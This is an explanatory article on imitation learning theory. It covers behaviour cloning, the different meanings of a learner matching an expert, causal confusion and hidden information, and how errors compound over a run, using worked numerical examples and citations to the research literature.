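# Imitation learning from demonstrations: when a learner can match an expert and how much data it needs

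## Imitation learning and what it means to match an expert

Imitation learning is machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of how an expert acted. The expert is the person or program the system copies, and the learner (or imitator) is the system in training. Some papers use the terms "learning from demonstration" or "apprenticeship learning" instead, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) treats all of these as names for one field.

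Reinforcement learning, the better-known way to train a system that acts, lets the system try things and adjusts it according to a numerical reward. An imitator gets demonstrations instead of a reward. Each demonstration is a record of one run of the expert, containing the situations the expert met and the action it took in each. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the usual reason for this approach, which is that people can often show a task easily but struggle to write down a reward that would produce the same behaviour. For example, it is much easier to show a robot how to pick up a cup than to write a formula that rewards good grasps but not motions that merely resemble them.

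Related methods use other inputs or have other aims. Some learn from video, which shows what happened but not which controls the expert moved. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward that explains the expert's choices. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish imitation from knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns from the probabilities a teacher network gave to all the possible actions, whereas an imitator learns only from the one action the expert took.

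### States, actions and runs

The theory models the expert's task as a Markov decision process, a standard description of sequential decisions. At each step, the expert or the learner takes an action a in the current state x, and the world moves to a next state. This move may be random, with probabilities that depend only on x and a. A run ends after H steps, where H is called the horizon. A policy π is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state; a deterministic policy puts all of the probability on one action. A policy and a world together determine a probability distribution over whole runs.

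Each step also has a reward, and J(π) is the average total reward that policy π collects in a run. Foster and colleagues scale rewards so that the total for a run lies between 0 and R. R is 1 if only the success of the whole run counts, and H if every step can earn a point. The learner never sees the rewards. They represent what the system's users care about, and the theorist uses them only afterwards to evaluate the learned policy. The theory compares that policy with the expert's own J rather than the best possible J, so it doesn't assume that the expert is good.

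Driving is the classic example. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University after training on 1,200 simulated road images. Two years later, his *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described training the network on a human driver's steering instead, which took about five minutes.

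In the later system, the state is the camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels. The action is a steering direction, encoded by 30 output units running from sharp left to sharp right. The policy is the network, which has five hidden units, and a run is one drive. The system handled 25 images a second, so driving half a mile at the van's top speed of 20 miles an hour takes 90 seconds and 2,250 decisions. The network learned without a reward, though a sensible one would be the share of the drive that the van spends on the road. A single image is only approximately the state, because it leaves out the van's speed and whatever the driver remembers of the road behind.

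Text generation fits the same framework, though less obviously. When a model has to continue "The capital of France is", the state is the prefix, meaning the prompt and everything written after it so far. The action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and the next state is just the prefix with that token appended. The expert is whoever wrote the training text, H is the length of the continuation in tokens, and the reward might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Foster and colleagues set up language modelling this way, as do Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Conveniently, the state in text contains the whole history of the run, which a camera image does not.

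### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to imitate and still the most common. It treats imitation as plain prediction.

1. Record. The expert performs the task n times, and someone stores every state with the action that the expert took in it.
2. Fit. A training algorithm looks for the policy that best predicts the recorded actions from the recorded states.
3. Run. The learner acts on its own, and its actions now influence which states it meets.

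"Best predicts" needs a definition. One could count wrong predictions, and the early theory did. The usual choice today is the log loss, under which each recorded action costs log(1/p), where p is the probability that the policy gave to that action. At p = 0.5 the cost is 0.69, at p = 0.01 it is 4.6, and at p = 0 it is infinite. Training picks the policy with the smallest total over all recorded runs and steps:

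Σ over runs Σ over steps log( 1 / π(a | x) )

For a language model this is ordinary next-token training.

Minimising the log loss, unlike minimising the number of mistakes, selects the policy under which the recorded runs, taken whole, were most probable. The probability of a run is the chance of its first state multiplied, at each step, by the policy's probability for the action and the world's probability for the next state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum in which the world's terms are the same for every policy. Those terms don't affect which policy makes the runs most probable, so behaviour cloning with the log loss needs no model of how roads or vans behave. As Foster and colleagues point out, it is a maximum-likelihood estimate of the expert's distribution over runs.

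An imitation learner chooses its policy from a fixed set of candidates called the policy class. For a neural network, these are all the policies that some setting of its weights produces. Realizability is the assumption that the policy class contains the expert's own policy. Much of the encouraging theory depends on this assumption, but it can be hard to guarantee. Foster and colleagues ensured it in their experiments by using trained networks as experts and giving each learner the same architecture as its expert. If a human driver steers using something that was visible two bends ago but is now out of view, no function of the current image will reproduce the steering, however many weights the network has. The failure of realizability is called misspecification. Rohatgi and colleagues identify this kind of mismatch as one source of it, and a model too small for the distribution of text on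 the internet as another.

Everything so far is offline imitation, in which the learner gets only the recordings. In interactive imitation (often called "online"), the learner acts during training and is told what action the expert would have taken in each state the learner reaches. This takes up the expert's time, and some experts are unavailable.

Fixed recordings of an expert typically lack examples of recovering from mistakes. Pomerleau's driver kept to the middle of the road, so the recordings never showed how to get back from the edge. A network that strayed would have had no examples to follow, and one error would likely have led to the next. Pomerleau used software to create the missing examples. It shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to stand up to 1.25 metres to one side or to point up to six degrees off course, and it recomputed the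 steering to bring the van back to the driver's line. He could do this because he knew exactly how the camera was positioned relative to the ground, but few tasks have geometry that makes this so easy.

### Four meanings of a match

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis remark that imitation learning is ambiguous about what it means for a learner to match its expert, since the precise path matters in some tasks, while in others a different path to a similar result is enough. A claim that a learner matches its expert can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may be poor evidence for another.

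Action agreement is the easiest kind of match to check. It means that the learner seldom picks a different action from the expert in situations the expert encounters. For a deterministic expert, the measure is the probability of a wrong action at step h of an expert run, averaged over all H steps, which anyone can estimate from held-out recordings. If the expert chooses at random, as a writer does among several good next words, it would disagree with itself on a second try, so it makes more sense to compare probabilities than to count disagreements. The estimate applies only to the kind of situation in the recordings. Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other, because it had learned to rely on the position of the ditch, which was now on the left.

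Most users care more about matching the expert's reward, which means keeping the regret, J(expert) − J(learner), small. High action agreement does not guarantee this. Suppose a delivery route has 100 decisions. The expert keeps going at 99 of them and turns right at one junction, which is the only way to reach the address. The reward is 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. A learner that always keeps going agrees with 99 per cent of the expert's recorded decisions but never arrives, so its expected reward is 0 while the expert's is 1. This failure involves neither bad luck nor drift into unfamiliar situations. Average agreement hides it by weighting every decision equally, even though one mattered more than the others. The same problem occurs in text when a worked arithmetic solution has a single wrong digit in its last line.

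Doing as well as the expert doesn't imply choosing the same actions, either. A learner that takes a different route to the same address may disagree with the expert at most junctions and still arrive every time. So neither test implies the other, at least when there is only one reward.

A run-level match is stricter, requiring the learner to produce each possible run about as often as the expert does. Stating this formally requires a distance between probability distributions. Below, P is the expert's distribution over runs, Q is the learner's, and the sums are over all possible runs τ. Three measures are common in the literature.

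- Total variation: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(τ) − Q(τ)|. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event.
- Squared Hellinger distance: Hel²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))². It measures how poorly the two distributions overlap, from 0 when they are identical to 2 when they have no run in common.
- KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(τ) log( P(τ) / Q(τ) ). It is the extra log loss per run, on average, from using Q to predict runs that come from P.

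Foster and colleagues define squared Hellinger distance without the factor of ½ that some authors include. With this definition, TV² ≤ Hel² ≤ 2·TV, so if either distance goes to zero, the other does too, though perhaps more slowly. KL divergence is never smaller than squared Hellinger distance and can be far larger. If the expert writes a certain sentence once in a million runs and the learner gives it probability zero, KL(P‖Q) is infinite, while the total variation may be no more than one in a million. This is roughly why Foster and colleagues prove their results in Hellinger distance, even though KL seems the natural choice given the training loss.

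If the learner's distribution over runs is close to the expert's, its expected reward is also close, for every reward function whose total over a run lies between 0 and 1. Rohatgi and colleagues explain that the largest gap in expected reward across these functions is exactly TV(P, Q), the total variation distance between the two distributions, provided that the state contains the history of the run. The reward function that produces this gap gives 1 to the runs that the expert produces more often than the learner and 0 to all others. It has to judge the run as a whole, and a reward at the last step can do that only if the last state records what came before, as the prefix does in text. If the state doesn't record the history, total variation is still an upper limit on the gap. With a total variation of 0.02, for example, the expected rewards differ by at most 0.02 under any of these reward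 functions.

Matching the expert's whole distribution is more than any single known goal requires. The learner that reaches the address by another road has a total variation distance near 1 from the expert but zero regret. However, the recordings contain no reward, so the learner can't tell from them which departures are harmless, and copying the whole distribution is the safe response.

When the expert is deterministic, total variation over runs is the probability that the learner departs at least once in a run from what the expert would have done. A learner that matches the expert over whole runs therefore also agrees with its actions. In the delivery example, the learner disagrees with the expert at 1 per cent of decisions but departs from it at least once in every run.

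A learner can closely match an expert at the level of whole runs and still have rare disasters far more often. Suppose the expert crashes in one run in a million and the learner in one run in a hundred, a 10,000-fold increase, and the two are otherwise alike. The total variation is 0.01 and the squared Hellinger distance is slightly less. If a crash counts for no more than any other failed run, the average reward changes by at most a hundredth. KL(P‖Q), the divergence that training with the log loss reduces, is also 0.01. The reverse divergence KL(Q‖P), with the learner's distribution first, is somewhat larger, at 0.08. The log loss penalizes the learner for giving low probability to things the expert did, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to things the expert almost never does.

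So anyone who worries about crashes should ask for a rare-event match, which requires Q(A) ≤ c · P(A) for every event A and some modest constant c. At c = 1.01, this condition keeps the total variation below 0.01 and is the strongest of the four. At c = 10, it no longer implies a run-level match, because the learner's everyday behaviour may differ greatly from the expert's as long as no event, including a crash, is more than ten times as likely under the learner.

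It is also the hardest of the four to check by testing. A thousand test drives would very probably reveal a crash if the learner crashes once in a hundred runs, but almost certainly not if it crashes once in 50,000, which is still twenty times the expert's rate.

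## Whether the demonstrations determine the expert's behaviour

Even unlimited demonstrations may not be enough for a learner to match the expert. Two different policies might fit them equally well, or the policy that fits them best might behave badly when it runs.

### What unlimited data recovers

Take one state x in which the expert turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. If the learner's policy turns left with probability q, its average log loss in this state is 0.7·log(1/q) + 0.3·log(1/(1 − q)). This comes to 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at q = 0.9. The minimum is 0.611, at q = 0.7, which is the expert's own probability. The same holds for any number of actions, because the average log loss in a state splits into two parts:

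average log loss in x = entropy of the expert's choice in x + KL( expert in x ‖ learner in x )

The entropy is the loss that the expert's own probabilities would give, and the learner's policy doesn't affect it. The KL divergence is zero only if the learner's probabilities equal the expert's. Matching those probabilities doesn't generally minimise the number of mistakes. If the expert turns left 70 per cent of the time and right 30 per cent, a policy that always turns left disagrees with the expert 30 per cent of the time, whereas one that copies the expert's probabilities disagrees 42 per cent of the time. A learner that minimised mistakes would therefore never turn right.

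With unlimited data, the policy with the lowest log loss matches the expert's action probabilities in every state the expert visits. This requires realizability. Training must also find the minimum, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, add that the learner must observe every relevant variable and that the data must cover every situation.

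When all of this holds, the learner also matches the expert over whole runs. It starts from the same distribution of first states as the expert and chooses actions with the same probabilities, so it reaches the same distribution of second states, and so on to the end of the run. The learner therefore matches the expert in all four senses, including for rare events.

### Situations the expert never visits

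The log loss is an average over recorded states, so it doesn't constrain the policy anywhere else. If a driver never touches the verge, two settings of the network's weights may have the same loss on any number of recordings, even though one steers back to the road from the verge and the other steers into the ditch. Which one training produces depends on the architecture and the starting weights.

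An exact copy of the expert would never reach the verge, so the lack of recordings there would do no harm. It matters once the copy is slightly wrong, or the system runs under conditions missing from the recordings. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three cases, all with unlimited data. In the first, the policy class contains the expert's policy, and cloning works. In the second, the class lacks the expert's policy, but the expert occasionally visits every state, so the recordings include some recoveries. In the third, the class lacks the expert's policy and the expert never visits some of the states the learner will reach, so the learner can't learn how to recover from them without asking the expert. Spencer and colleagues speculate that the second case is common in practice, but they don't measure how common.

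Value-based imitators are exposed to this problem by design. They estimate how much reward each action leads to and aim to earn as much as the expert, not necessarily by acting the same way. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) proves that an important class of them can fall short of the expert even with unlimited demonstrations. Such a learner doesn't try to visit the same states as the expert, so it can end up in states the demonstrations don't cover.

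### Inputs that accompany the action

Coverage can also fail when two inputs nearly always occur together. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. When the network drives, however, the light comes on only after the network itself has braked, so a network that relies on the light doesn't brake for a pedestrian. An identical network that can't see the dashboard has to respond to the pedestrian instead, so it drives better.

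de Haan and colleagues call this causal confusion (also causal misidentification). They tested it in two simple control tasks and three Atari games by showing some learners the expert's previous action alongside the usual input. In the games, this was a small symbol printed on the screen. All of the policies reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. Without the extra input, learners approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. With it, they needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the learners with the extra input had the lower held-out loss of the two groups but also the lower reward.

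They found the same pattern in a driving experiment by Wang and others, which used the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one of the two networks received the car's recent path as input.

| | Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | Distance (higher is better) | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

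The intervals around the values in the last two columns are wide (6.49 ± 5.72 collisions, for example), so the reversal in the ranking is better evidence than the size of any one gap. Previous actions cause this problem so often that *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) gives it a name, the "copycat problem".

Spencer and colleagues dispute the diagnosis. In these experiments the learner observes everything that influences the expert, so with unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, the cloned policy would ignore the light. They attribute the failure to limited data or a limited policy class, made worse because the learner's actions feed back into its inputs. This seems right as a matter of theory, and it fits the finding that some of the confused learners caught up when they had more demonstrations. But only recordings in which the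 previous action differs from the right one would help, and an expert who acts smoothly produces few of them.

Statistical tests on the recordings can't easily identify which inputs matter either. In the hill-climbing task MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input gave about the expert's action once the previous state and action were known. The two inputs the expert used gave 0.013 and 0.019 bits, while the irrelevant one gave 0.027. This happens because the current state follows exactly from the previous state and action, so it adds almost nothing once they are known. De Haan and colleagues instead trained one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, ran it with different subsets, and kept the subset that earned the most reward. This took tens of trial runs on the two control tasks, but each run needs a score, and a learner with only recordings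 has neither the runs nor the scores.

### An expert who knows more than the learner

More data cannot fix the problem when the expert acts on something the learner never observes. Suppose a robot makes a run of 20 trips through a building, using either the left or the right door on each trip. A coin toss before the run decides which of the two doors is safe for all 20 trips. The expert knows the result and always uses the safe door. After each trip, a sensor reports whether the door used was safe, and it is right three times in four. The recordings contain the doors used and the sensor reports but not the coin toss. The learner has unlimited recordings, a perfect memory of the run so far, and a policy class that can represent any rule based on that memory.

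On the first trip, the cloned policy chooses each door with probability 0.5, because the expert went left in half of the recordings. This is the best possible prediction of the expert's choice, but it means the policy uses the unsafe door half the time. On later trips the policy always repeats its first choice, because in every recording the expert kept to one door whatever the sensor reported. So in half of its runs, the policy uses the unsafe door on all 20 trips, even though the sensor reports "unsafe" on about 15 of them.

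Testing the clone on held-out recordings doesn't reveal any of this. The clone is uncertain only about the first trip, so it predicts 97.5 per cent of the expert's choices correctly, and its log loss averages 0.035 per decision. No policy without access to the result of the coin toss can do better on either measure.

The argument that an exact copy of the action probabilities reproduces whole runs fails here because it requires the next state to depend only on the recorded state and the action. The sensor report also depends on the coin toss. In the recordings, the sensor reports "safe" after 75 per cent of trips, since the expert always chose well, compared with 50 per cent in the learner's runs.

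A fallible expert makes the mechanism easier to see. Suppose the expert picks the safe door on only 90 per cent of trips, independently each time. The learner goes left and the sensor reports "unsafe". The cloned policy's next choice is the one that Bayes' rule would predict if an expert had produced this history:

- if left is safe: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.1125
- if right is safe: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.0375

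In each line, the three factors are the coin toss, the probability that the expert would go left, and the probability of the sensor's report. The result is a probability of 0.75 that left is safe, even though the sensor's report, the only real evidence, suggests that it is unsafe. Including the middle factor is a mistake because the learner chose the door by guessing. The choice would be evidence only if the expert had made it. Without this factor, the probability is 0.25. The error grows with every trip, because each trip to the left multiplies the odds that left is safe by 9, while an "unsafe" report only divides them by 3.

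| Trips so far, all to the left with the report "unsafe" | Cloned policy: probability that left is safe | Cloned policy: probability of going left next | Own actions ignored: probability that left is safe | Own actions ignored: probability of going left next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

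Whether a clone that has settled on the wrong door can escape depends on how reliable the expert and the sensor are. If the expert is right with probability p and the sensor with probability s, the log-odds on the wrong door change on each trip by an average of

(2p − 1)·log(p/(1 − p)) − (2s − 1)·log(s/(1 − s))

This is positive whenever p is larger than s. In this example it is 1.76 − 0.55 = 1.21. If the runs were much longer than 20 trips, the clone would settle permanently on the unsafe door in about 37 per cent of them. If the sensor were more reliable than the expert, the clone would eventually correct itself. A more reliable expert can therefore produce a worse clone, because the clone gives its own guesses more weight.

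### Actions as interventions

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe this error as a "self-delusion" and analyse it for sequence models in general, meaning models that predict each item in a sequence from those before it. Their correction uses a distinction from the theory of causal inference. Conditioning on an action treats it as something observed, which may reveal what its author knew. Intervening, written do(a), treats it as something set from outside, which reveals nothing about its causes. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o what the world returns, then

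conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The two formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the expert's probability of the action. The learner should condition on the expert's actions and on the world's responses, but treat its own actions as interventions.

They simulated both rules on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulled the best arm 60 per cent of the time. They showed three runs of 20 pulls for each rule. With conditioning, the learner settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, and in one of those it chose the same arm on 19 of the 20 pulls. With intervening, the learner was choosing the best arm almost every time by the end of all three runs. Six runs are too few to establish the pattern, but the two-door arithmetic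 gives a reason to expect it.

Ortega and colleagues note that this bias remains however expressive the model is and however much data it has. Finding the right policy requires knowing what causes what, which may be impossible to determine from recordings alone. Suppose the two-door building has no coin toss, and whichever door the robot uses first becomes the safe one. An expert who picks a door at random and then keeps to it would produce the same recordings as the all-knowing expert. The cloned policy is perfect in this building but fails in half of its runs in the original one.

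If an expert who knows the hidden fact θ is available during training, interactive imitation solves the problem directly. Fixed recordings can't replace the expert, because if the learner goes left where the recorded expert went right, the rest of that recording no longer applies. A recording that starts with "left" doesn't help either, since the expert in it probably went left because left was safe. Ortega and colleagues therefore regard learning from recordings alone as an open problem that needs some assumption about what the expert knew. They also expect the harm to be negligible where the learner's observations already reveal most of the hidden fact.

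### When memory is enough

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ask when a learner can make up for missing information by remembering the run so far. They study tasks with a hidden context that stays fixed during a run, like the coin toss. They compare the learner's and the expert's average reward per step as the length of the run goes to infinity, so early mistakes don't count against the learner if it eventually performs as well as the expert.

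They prove this is possible under three conditions. The history must eventually reveal what matters about the context. The expert must be able to recover from the learner's early mistakes with limited loss of reward. And the policy class must contain a policy that approaches the expert's behaviour as the history grows, which they call asymptotic realizability. Under these conditions, the gap in average reward between learner and expert goes to zero for learners that train on their own runs. Some of these learners query the expert during training. Others only compare their own runs with the recordings, though they still have to act in the world or a simulator.

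Behaviour cloning has no such guarantee. Its error bound adds up the errors at every step, whereas the bound for the other learners depends only on the error that remains in the long run. Swamy and colleagues show that this can matter with the example of a learner that walks along a cliff and falls off at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). The chance of an error at each step shrinks to zero, but the chance that the learner is still on the cliff after T steps is only 1/(T + 1).

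In the paper's own version of the five-armed slot machine, which adds noisy feedback, learners trained on their own runs matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Cloning succeeded only at some settings, and a slight change in the error rate of the expert or the feedback could make it fail. When it failed, the cloned learner picked an arm at random and was still pulling it after 2,000 steps, so it had the right arm in one run out of five. Cloning worked over a wider range of settings when the expert was less accurate, as the two-door formula would suggest.

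Another experiment used simulated running robots whose target speed only the expert knew at the start. Each learner began with 25 demonstrations of up to 1,000 steps, and some learners also saw the last five steps. This memory made behaviour cloning worse on average but caused no sharp decline for DAgger, an interactive method. The experiment used only four training runs per method, and five steps is a short memory. It is therefore better evidence that cloned policies repeat their earlier actions than that memory can fully replace the missing information.

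### Work on hidden information since 2025

Recent methods try to learn from fixed recordings by assuming more about what is hidden. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates facts that only the expert sees from noise that neither the expert nor the learner sees. In its airline pricing example, the people who set profit margins know about seasonal demand, which the data omit, but don't know about the fluctuating costs that also shift the final price. Because these costs persist for a while, they affect both the recent history and the current price, and a policy cloned from the data reproduces their effect as if the expert had intended it.

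Shao and colleagues agree that the expert's policy is generally impossible to identify without further assumptions. They assume that the noise is added to the action and that noise at one step is independent of noise k steps earlier. History from at least k steps back then helps to predict the current state but is unrelated to the current noise, so they can use it as what economists call an instrument, to separate intention from noise. The larger k is, the weaker the instrument. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) also uses instruments, to handle hidden causes that affect several successive actions.

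Shao and colleagues aim for a policy that takes the expert's average action given the whole history. The two-door building with the all-knowing expert has no such noise in the actions, so there this policy is exactly the cloned policy. The method therefore removes the bias from noise, but the learner can still mistake its own actions for evidence.

In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) study a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The expert sees which way the robot is facing, but the learner sees only a compass whose reading also depends on the wind, which changes between training and use. Learners that used every available input had a success rate near zero. A clone that left out the compass and other inputs that a causal diagram marked as unsafe reached 88.9 per cent of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, 71.2 per cent in a large maze and 30.8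 per cent in a humanoid task that took over 1,000 steps. Choosing the right inputs did not stop small errors from accumulating over long runs. The paper's two proposed algorithms averaged about 90 per cent, but they practise in the environment and need to know the causal diagram, which researchers can write down themselves in a simulation.

### Recognising the failure

The usual symptom of hidden information is a policy that predicts held-out demonstrations well but performs badly when it runs. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this symptom for causal confusion. Ordinary errors that build up over a run can look the same, but two further signs help narrow down the cause. The learner may repeat its last action despite contrary feedback, and giving it more history may lower the held-out loss but make its runs worse.

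The most useful check is to train on increasing numbers of demonstrations and plot the policy's performance in actual runs alongside its held-out loss. If performance keeps rising, the problem is probably too little data or thin coverage. If performance levels off well below the expert's while the held-out loss is near its minimum, hidden information is a likely cause, though a policy class that can't represent the expert may also cause this.

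Comparing how the world responds to the expert and to the learner can help separate these two explanations. If nothing relevant is hidden, the same recorded history followed by the same action should lead to the same distribution of next observations, whoever chose the action. In the two-door building, however, after a first trip through the left door, the sensor reports "safe" 75 per cent of the time for the all-knowing expert and 50 per cent for the learner. This test needs runs of the learner but no further help from the expert. A difference may also mean that conditions have changed since the recordings, as the wind did in the maze, so the two sets of runs should take place under the same conditions.

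## How errors grow over a sequence of decisions

Even when nothing relevant is hidden from it, a learner trained on limited data makes some mistakes. Mislabeling one photograph doesn't make the next one harder to label, but an imitator's first mistake can lead to others. For example, a driving network that drifts to the edge of the road may make more mistakes there if it never saw the edge in training. This growth of error over a run is called compounding error.

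### The quadratic bound

The standard bound on this growth comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose each of the H decisions in a run can earn up to one point, the expert is deterministic, and the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step. In the worst case, the learner is lost after its first error and earns nothing more, while the expert would have earned a point every time. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument:

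1. To make its first error at step t, the learner must get t − 1 decisions right and the next one wrong. The probability of this is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1).
2. It then loses the point for step t and for every later step, which makes H − t + 1 points.
3. The expected loss is the sum of these products: εH + ε(1 − ε)(H − 1) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(H−1).
4. The powers of (1 − ε) are at most 1, so the sum is at most ε(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2, which is no more than εH².

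The horizon enters twice because a longer run has more chances for a first error and more steps left to lose after it.

With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the learner makes at least one error in 9.5 per cent of its runs, and its expected loss is about 4.9 points out of 100. If each error cost only one step, the expected loss would be 0.1. The gap widens with the horizon:

| Expected loss at ε = 0.001 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 | H = 10,000 |
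|---|---|---|---|
| Each error costs one step | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Each error costs ten steps | about 1 | about 10 | about 100 |
| The learner never recovers | 4.9 | 368 | 9,001 |

In the last row, the loss at first grows almost with the square of the horizon, then levels off towards H because the learner can't lose more than the H points available. The well-known claim that language models must go wrong in long texts also assumes that a model never recovers from an error.

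The bound holds even if the error rate varies from step to step. Until its first error, the learner does exactly what the expert would have done, so it meets the same situations with the same probabilities. An error rate measured on the expert's recordings is therefore enough. If that rate averages ε over a run of H steps, the probability that the learner has made an error by any given step is at most Hε. After its first error, the learner loses at most one point per step, so the loss over the run is at most H × Hε = εH².

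In the two-door building, where a clone guesses on the first trip and then repeats its guess, the loss equals this limit. The clone's average error on the expert's runs is 2.5 per cent and H is 20, so the limit is 0.025 × 400 = 10. With one point for each safe trip, the clone loses 10 points on average, because half of its runs earn nothing. All of its error falls on the first step, where a mistake loses the most points.

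### Recoverability

The rows of the table differ only in how much one error costs. Recoverability is the property that a wrong action costs little if the expert takes over afterwards. To define it exactly, let Q(x, a) be the expected reward from taking action a in state x and leaving every later decision to the expert. A task is recoverable with constant u if

Q(x, expert's action) − Q(x, a) ≤ u

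for every action a, at every step and in every state the learner reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved that the learner's expected loss is then at most uHε′, where ε′ is its error rate in the situations it reaches itself.

The proof uses runs in which the learner makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest, so the expert makes every decision at t = 0 and the learner makes every decision at t = H. Raising t by one gives the learner one more decision, which lowers the reward only if the learner gets it wrong, and then by at most u. The expected number of wrong actions over the whole run is Hε′, so the total loss is at most uHε′.

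If ε′ is 0.001 and H is 100, u = 1 gives a loss of at most 0.1. At the edge of a cliff, the first wrong action loses all the remaining points, so u = 100 and the loss is at most 10. The actual loss of 4.9 is about half that because a fall late in the run loses fewer points than an early one. Most tasks are between these two cases. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the run is. For example, if a wrong action loses one point at first and half as much at each later step, the total loss from that action never exceeds 2.

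Recoverability describes what the expert could do from the learner's position, but the learner may not know how to do it. A driver can quickly steer from the verge back onto the road, but a clone that has never seen the verge may stay there until the end of the run. Then u is small, but ε′ is far larger than ε, the error rate on the expert's recordings. Spencer and colleagues relate the two rates through coverage. If the learner visits no situation more than C times as often as the expert does, then ε′ is at most Cε, and the loss of a cloned policy is at most uCHε. With u = 1 and C = 10, the loss in the example is at most 1 point. If the expert never visits the verge, no finite C exists and only the quadratic bound applies.

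Training the learner in situations it reaches itself doesn't remove the problem when mistakes can't be undone. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) shows that, in such tasks, an error rate of κ in a single state can lose reward on the order of κH², even if the expert is available to correct the learner. To keep the loss at a fixed share of the total reward, the error rate has to fall in proportion to 1/H. In the example, a run ten times as long needs an error rate of about 0.0001 to keep the loss near 5 per cent.

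It is also unclear whether the expert is the right reference point when the learner can't copy it. A skilled driver may escape a skid with a manoeuvre that no policy in the learner's class can perform, so u would be misleadingly small. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) treats the choice of measure in this setting as an open question.

### What no learner can avoid

The quadratic bound limits the loss of a policy whose error rate is known. It does not show how quickly more demonstrations reduce that rate, or whether a method other than cloning could avoid the quadratic growth. Ross and Bagnell supported their bound with an example in which a policy with error rate ε loses about εH². But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would not produce this policy, because it matches the expert perfectly on this example after a single demonstration.

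Rajaraman and colleagues then prove a limit that applies to every method. Let |S| be the number of states and N the number of demonstrations. For any learner, there is a task with a deterministic expert in which the expected loss is at least a constant times

min{ H, |S|H²/N }

The task that proves this has three kinds of state:

- One bad state earns nothing and has no way out.
- |S| − 2 rare states each come up with probability 1/(N + 1) at any step.
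- One common state comes up the rest of the time.

In every state except the bad one, only one action is correct. It earns one point, and the next state is then drawn from the same distribution each time. Every other action leads to the bad state. The correct action is chosen at random, separately for each state and step. The expert always takes the correct action, so it earns all H points.

At any step, a particular rare state is missing from all N demonstrations with probability (1 − 1/(N + 1))^N, or about 0.37. If the learner meets that state at that step, it has to guess, because the recordings show neither what the expert does there nor what the other actions lead to. With two actions to choose from, it guesses wrong half the time. With ten rare states, the error rate is about 10 × 0.37 × 0.5/N = 1.84/N per step, so 1,840 demonstrations bring ε down to 0.001. Since the bad state has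 no exit, a run of 100 steps then loses the same 4.9 points as before. Keeping the loss at 4.9 points over 200 steps takes about four times as many demonstrations.

Access to the expert doesn't help here. Suppose the learner can act for N runs and ask for the right action in every state it reaches. As soon as it departs from the expert's advice, it lands in the bad state and learns nothing more in that run. It learns most by following the expert to the end, which produces an ordinary demonstration. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that when the expert is deterministic, behaviour cloning never does worse than this limit by more than a constant factor, so no method can improve on cloning by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

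This worst case depends on several features that real tasks may lack. The first is that mistakes are permanent. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reports that in recoverable tasks, a learner that can query the expert has a loss of order u|S|H/N, with u in place of one factor of H.

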